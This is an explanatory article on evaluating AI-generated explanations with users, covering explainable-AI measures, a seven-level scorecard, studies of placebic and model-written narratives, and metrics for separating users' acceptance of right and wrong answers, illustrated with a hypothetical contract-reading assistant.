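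Plans cover what happens next better than answers do, and people approving actions need to know this. Both are weakest on limits, failures and recovery. The interviewees needed to know how a system fails as much as how it works, and the people who trusted the currency plan missed a failure of this kind. An assistant can write a paragraph on any of these topics if someone asks, but the paragraph would be useful only if it included information about the assistant's own past mistakes and about which actions the user can undo. Current explanations rarely include either, so the critics' objection that explanations don't serve the user's task still largely holds.

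## How to evaluate these explanations with users

Suppose a developer makes the assistant end every answer about a contract with a list of the documents it did not consider. The manager lacked this information, but she might ignore the list, or take it as a sign that the assistant is careful and trust the answer more. The developer can find out how she would react only by testing the list with people like her. The naturalistic critics gave detailed advice on such tests, and most of it still applies, although they were not writing about systems that may explain the same answer differently each time.

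### Six things to measure

*Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) proposes six measures and recommends using several together. The right-hand column of the table lists what each measure needs when a language model writes the explanations, and is not from the paper.

| Measure | How the critics would take it | What a language model requires |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation goodness | Researchers who didn't build the system answer seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the explanation has enough detail | Several explanations of each answer, and a check of their facts |
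| Satisfaction | Users rate seven similar statements after working with the system | A record of the exact text each user read |
| Mental model | Users predict outputs, draw diagrams or find errors in an explanation | Predictions of how often the model will give an answer, since it may not always give the same one |
| Curiosity | Users tick their reasons each time they ask for an explanation | A record of follow-up questions, and of wrong answers that prompted none |
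| Trust and reliance | Users rate eight statements, ideally several times | Separate counts of the right and wrong answers they accept |
| Joint performance | Researchers record success, speed and how easily users can correct the system | Results from many runs, including the time users spend checking |

The satisfaction scale has had little testing. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, reports that 35 people at a DARPA meeting judged whether the scale's statements were relevant. Eight students and junior researchers then used it to rate good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. This difference was large but narrowly missed statistical significance because there were so few raters. The bad explanations were also easy to recognise, because they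 were sparse and included irrelevant details and some false statements. The assistant's paragraph about clause 9 is clear and relevant, so the scale might not detect what is wrong with it.

Trust ratings have a similar problem. One of the eight statements is that the user can count on the tool to be correct "all the time". A manager who strongly agrees gets a high trust score, but no current language model warrants that trust. The score is informative only alongside a record of which of the tool's answers she accepted.

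To examine users' mental models, researchers could ask them which contract questions the assistant is likely to get wrong. If a user says "long ones" but most of the errors involve amendments, she has misunderstood the system, even if she is satisfied. The critics suggest that 10 to 12 representative people may be enough for this part of a study. They recommend using more than one method, because different methods can give conflicting results. In one study they cite, people who drew better diagrams of a system weren't better at predicting what it would do.

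They also call adoption perhaps "the most powerful and direct" way to evaluate performance, because a system that people readily take up probably works for them. This fits poorly with their other arguments. They acknowledge in the same passage that many users may adopt a system because shallow explanations satisfy them. An assistant that persuades people to accept its errors could also be very popular.

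### Explanations that differ between runs

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) lists instability among the causes of harmful explanations. Its example is SHAP, which can identify different features as important when run twice on the same loan application. When a language model explains the same answer twice, its wording, reasons and omissions can change.

A study that tests only one of the explanations an assistant might generate can misjudge how often users accept its answer. Suppose the assistant writes ten explanations of its wrong answer about clause 9, and two of them mention the amendment. Users accept the answer 70% of the time when the explanation omits the amendment and 20% of the time when the explanation includes it. Across all ten explanations, users would accept the answer 60% of the time. But if the researchers generate one explanation and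 show it to everyone, they will measure either 70% or 20%, and adding participants won't correct this.

A better method is to keep the answer fixed, generate several explanations of it, and assign them to participants at random. The researchers should record the model's version and settings. If participants can ask follow-up questions, the study can compare ways of explaining but not individual texts. In that case, the researchers should keep the transcripts to see what the model told each participant.

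### The Explanation Scorecard

The critics also developed a way to assess explanations before any user sees them. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues, 2023) presents a seven-level Scorecard that extends the critics' earlier scale of support for the user's own understanding. The contract examples in the table are invented.

| Level | What the user gets | Contract example |
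|---|---|---|
| 1. Surface features | What the system looked at | Clause 9, highlighted |
| 2. Successes | Cases it got right | Three contracts it read correctly |
| 3. Failures | Cases it got wrong | A contract whose amendment it overlooked |
| 4. AI reasoning | How it decides | "I find the termination clause and compare its deadline with today's date" |
| 5. Diagnosis of failures | Why it got cases wrong | "I sometimes guess what an amendment contains from its title" |
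| 6. Exploration | A way to change the case and see the new output | She removes the amendment and runs the question again |
| 7. Interactive adaptation | A way to correct the system, so that both it and the user improve | She marks the amendment as relevant, and the assistant checks amendments from then on |

A system receives the highest level that any part of its explanation reaches. Hoffman and colleagues scored 34 systems from articles published during the DARPA programme. Most fell at levels 1, 4 or 6, and none at level 5. At first, two raters agreed on only about half of the scores. They reached full agreement after three rounds of scoring, in which they discussed their differences and revised the definitions, so another team might not reach the same scores.

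Language models create a new difficulty because they can write a sentence in the style of almost any level. The sentence in the table about guessing from titles looks like a diagnosis, but the assistant could produce it without anyone having studied its mistakes. Raters would therefore need to check what supports the text. Level 3 should require real failures from a record, level 5 a diagnosis that someone has tested, and level 6 an actual rerun. Raters should also score several runs and report the range.

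Even a well-supported high score doesn't show that an explanation helps. Hoffman and colleagues suggest comparing the levels in experiments, but such experiments were rare. Of the 165 reports they started with, only 11 described methods and results from tests with people.

### Realistic tasks, representative users and interviews

The last three of the critics' twelve principles concern how to run such tests. The tenth is that people should work on realistic tasks. Hoffman and colleagues advise against developing explanations on a convenient substitute, such as classifying birds. They point out that most studies give one person one task and one program, but people at work use several systems and have colleagues with conflicting goals. The task must also be hard enough that the AI can help, because people have little interest in understanding a system that is always less skilled than they are.

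With a language model, a realistic task includes writing the prompt. The manager's wording affects the answer, and a study that supplies the questions removes this part of her work. But if participants write their own prompts, they receive different answers, which makes the groups harder to compare. Researchers could supply answers to measure acceptance, and also let participants write their own prompts to see what they would ask.

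The eleventh principle is to recruit representative users and involve experts in the field from the start of development. Hoffman and colleagues accept early tests with non-experts on simplified tasks but warn that the results may not transfer. For an assistant that reads contracts, the sample should include managers who will act on its answers as well as lawyers who can check them.

The twelfth is to "get inside the heads" of users, mainly by interviewing them. Useful questions include what problems they found and why they think the system did what it did. Suppose two managers accept the answer about clause 9. One compared it with the clause but didn't know that amendments could matter, while the other found the paragraph convincing and didn't open the file. Both count equally toward the acceptance rate, but the first needs a prompt to look for amendments and the second needs a reason to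 open the file.

Interviews have their own weaknesses. People can misreport their reasons, as the shoppers who chose stockings did, so researchers should compare what participants say with a record of the documents they opened. Explaining something aloud can also improve a person's understanding of it, so participants interviewed during the study may become better at the task than ordinary users. It is safer to interview them after the last test or interview a separate group.

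### Placebic explanations and satisfied users

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues gave a well-known warning in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020). A proxy task replaces the real one, for instance when people predict an AI's output instead of using it to make a decision. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) summarises the paper as showing that neither users' ratings nor tests of their mental models predict well how people and an AI perform together. Prediction tasks could mislead because a manager may correctly predict that the assistant will say "yes, until 1 June" without knowing whether that is true.

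Shymanski and colleagues used placebic explanations, the uninformative kind introduced earlier, to test ratings. They asked 189 people to choose the best age for hypothetical people to start claiming US Social Security, the state pension. Participants practised on ten cases, seeing the correct age after each, and then took a test of ten more without help. During practice, one group received only the correct ages, a second also received placebic explanations, and a third also received useful ones. For someone who should claim at 70, the placebic text said that claiming at 70 would bring the most benefits in the long run. The useful text said that people with long lifespans should claim later to increase their monthly payments.

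| Explanations during practice | Average error in practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 years | 2.87 years |
| Placebic | 3.36 years | 3.05 years |
| Useful | 2.95 years | 2.52 years |

People given useful explanations made significantly smaller errors in the test than people given placebo explanations, but both groups were about equally satisfied with the AI agent that gave the explanations.

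According to the abstract, the useful explanations beat both alternatives on objective measures. People given these explanations earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than people given none (p = 0.036), but the difference in error was not quite significant (p = 0.073). Some of the ratings were informative, since people who felt the practice had prepared them well tended to make smaller errors. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so the study shows a weakness of satisfaction ratings but doesn't test a language model's explanations.

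### Well-rated narratives on five tasks

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested text from language models. A separate forecasting model predicted a household's weekly electricity use, and SHAP calculated how much each input had contributed to the prediction. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 then turned these numbers into short narratives. In an earlier study, narratives these two models produced in the same way had scored 4.29 and 4.66 out of 5 for quality.

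The researchers ran five experiments on 60 weeks of data. The table gives the share of correct judgements with and without a narrative.

| Task | Without narrative | With narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off a forecast was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, with a placebic control | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast would change if an input changed | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five examples, with or without narratives | 36.4% | 40.5% |
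| Recognise reliable forecasts | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise unreliable forecasts made from corrupted data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The last two rows come from one experiment. None of the differences in the first four rows was statistically significant, but recognition of unreliable forecasts fell by half. In the placebic control, where the narrative described a different week, 45.8% of judgements were correct.

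No people took part in these experiments. GPT-4o and R1 wrote the narratives and also acted as the judges, and the earlier quality scores came from language models too. Lukassen and colleagues think that the gap between quality and usefulness could be larger for people, who may be more easily swayed by fluent text. It could also be smaller, because the judges in the first three experiments already had the table of SHAP numbers that the narratives described, and a language model can read such a table more easily than most people. A homeowner who can't read the table might learn something from the narrative.

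The narratives also described another model's forecasts, so they weren't self-explanations. They were based on a calculation, unlike the assistant's account of clause 9.

The evidence that narratives raise confidence is weaker than the abstract suggests. In the first experiment, adding a narrative to the numbers had no significant effect on confidence (p = 0.62). In the second, real narratives raised it from 3.81 to 3.95 on a five-point scale. Placebic ones raised it to 3.90, which was not quite statistically significant.

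The first two experiments also show how much results can vary. In both, the judges did the same task with the same information, but their accuracy with a narrative was 39.2% in one and 47.9% in the other. The prompts may have been worded differently, but this gap is larger than any difference narratives made in the first four rows.

The two studies used different kinds of placebo. Shymanski and colleagues restated what people already knew, and they consider false or misleading text unsuitable as a control. By that standard, a narrative about a different week is a poor placebo because it gives the wrong reasons for the forecast. For the contract, a suitable placebo would be "The date follows from the termination terms that the parties agreed." A paragraph from someone else's contract would be unsuitable because it would introduce errors the manager might notice.

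### Counting right and wrong acceptances

Researchers need separate counts for right and wrong answers to know whether an explanation helps. Suppose a study includes $R$ right answers and $W$ wrong ones, and users accept $a_R$ of the right answers and $a_W$ of the wrong ones. Then

$$r = \frac{a_R}{R}, \qquad w = \frac{a_W}{W}, \qquad D = r - w, \qquad F = \frac{a_W}{a_R + a_W}$$

Here $r$ is the share of right answers that users accept, $w$ is the share of wrong answers they accept, $D$ is the difference between $r$ and $w$, and $F$ is the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

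In an invented case, an assistant gives 100 answers and 80 are right. Without explanations, users accept 64 right answers and 10 wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 76 right answers and 16 wrong ones.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of right answers ($r$) | 80% | 95% |
| Acceptance of wrong answers ($w$) | 50% | 80% |
| Difference ($D$) | 30 points | 15 points |
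| Share of accepted answers that are wrong ($F$) | 13.5% | 17.4% |
| Correct judgements | 74 | 80 |
| Errors caught | 10 | 4 |
| Total cost, if a wrong acceptance costs five times a wrong rejection | 66 | 84 |

A researcher who reported only correct judgements would conclude that the explanations helped, since the number rose from 74 to 80. But users caught only 4 of the 20 errors instead of 10. If rejecting a right answer costs one unit and accepting a wrong one costs $k$ units, the total cost is

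$$(R - a_R) + k\,a_W$$

With $k = 5$, the total is 16 + 50 = 66 without explanations and 4 + 80 = 84 with them. The totals are equal when $k = 2$, so the explanations are worth having only if a wrong acceptance costs less than twice as much as a wrong rejection. The manager's ratio is far higher, because an invalid notice would cost 500 times as much as rereading the amendment.

The result also depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If half of its answers were wrong and users kept the same acceptance rates, explanations would lower the share of correct judgements from 65% to 57.5% instead of raising it.

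The difference $D$ doesn't depend on the error rate, but it can change when users merely become readier to accept answers. Psychologists often use another measure of discrimination:

$$d' = Z(r) - Z(w)$$

$Z$ is the same conversion that Benk and Miller used for their threshold. In the invented case, $d'$ is 0.84 without explanations and 0.80 with them, so discrimination has hardly changed, although $D$ has halved. On this measure, the explanations made users more willing to accept answers, right or wrong. The extra harm is the same as if users had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the remedy may be different. A warning that makes users more cautious could reverse a general increase in acceptance, while users who can't tell right answers from wrong ones need better evidence.

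The last experiment by Lukassen and colleagues shows the same pattern. Without a narrative, the judges accepted 95.0% of the reliable forecasts and 70.0% of the unreliable ones. With a narrative, they accepted 98.3% and 85.0%. $D$ falls from 25 to 13 points, but $d'$ falls only from 1.12 to 1.09. In the paper's statistical model, narratives roughly tripled the odds that a judge would call a forecast reliable, whether or not it was reliable. So the narratives seem to have made the judges less suspicious of all forecasts, rather than worse at telling reliable forecasts from unreliable ones.

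### A study of the contract assistant

A study of the assistant's explanations could combine these methods in the following way.

1. **Controls.** One group sees only the answers, a second sees answers with placebic explanations, and a third sees answers with the assistant's real explanations. Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of having any text at all, and comparing the last two shows the effect of its content.
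2. **Error rates.** The assistant is wrong about as often as in ordinary use, and its mistakes are real ones, such as overlooked amendments. Palod and colleagues and Fernandes and colleagues used answers that were wrong half the time.
3. **Means to check.** Half of each group can open the contract and its amendments, and the other half can't. If explanations help only the first half, they probably work by directing people to evidence.
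4. **A later test.** A week afterwards, everyone judges new answers without explanations. People who have learned how the assistant fails should still catch more errors.
5. **Repeated use.** Some participants use the assistant for several weeks, and the researchers measure trust and acceptance at intervals.

Repeated use matters because people may settle on a level of trust before they have seen the system fail. *Measures for explainable AI* mentions findings that people begin to trust an AI after fewer than ten cases. If the assistant is wrong 5% of the time, the first ten answers have about a 60% chance of containing no error. A study that ends after ten answers would therefore mostly measure trust in an assistant that had not yet made an error.

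Participants should find out whether an answer was right only when they would in real life, which was not the case in the study by Bansal and colleagues. Researchers should also publish their prompts and the instructions they gave participants. Hoffman and colleagues found that none of the 33 articles they scored included the full instructions.

For each group, the main results would be $r$, $w$, the loss from mistakes and the time spent. The researchers should get advice on $k$ from people who would bear the losses, and choose it before they see the data. Otherwise they could pick a value that favours their explanations. Faithfulness needs the separate tests described earlier, because a user's decision doesn't show what produced the model's answer.

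### The cost, and when cheaper tests are enough

Such a study would be expensive, mainly because wrong answers are rare when error rates are realistic. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the acceptance of wrong answers from $w_1$ to $w_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,\bigl[w_1(1-w_1) + w_2(1-w_2)\bigr]}{(w_1 - w_2)^2}$$

judgements of wrong answers. For a rise from 50% to 60%, that is about 385. Suppose each participant judges 20 answers. If 20% are wrong, each person judges four wrong answers, so a group needs 97 people and the six groups need 582. If only 5% are wrong, each person judges one, and the six groups need 2,310 people. The true numbers would be higher when people judge several wrong answers each, because one person's judgements tend to resemble one another.

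Researchers could reduce this by including more wrong answers than users normally see, but participants might notice and become more suspicious. As a compromise, researchers could begin with a realistic error rate and add extra wrong answers near the end, so participants have little time to adjust.

The best argument for proxies is that developers can't repeat a study of this size each time they change a prompt, and the model may be out of date before the results appear. A checklist takes minutes, and language models can judge thousands of explanations without human participants. Such tests can eliminate explanations that are obviously unclear or contradict the source. Simulated judges can also suggest where to look for harm, as they did with the corrupted forecasts, although only a test with people can confirm the harm.

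The critics suggest that if a small group's mental models match its performance, later studies might measure only performance, which takes less work. A developer could validate other proxies the same way, by running the full study on a few versions of the explanation and checking whether the simpler test ranks them in the same order. She would have to repeat the comparison after a major change to the model, since a proxy that worked for short explanations may fail for long reasoning traces. If users rate one version highest but catch more errors with another, she can't use their ratings to choose between later versions.
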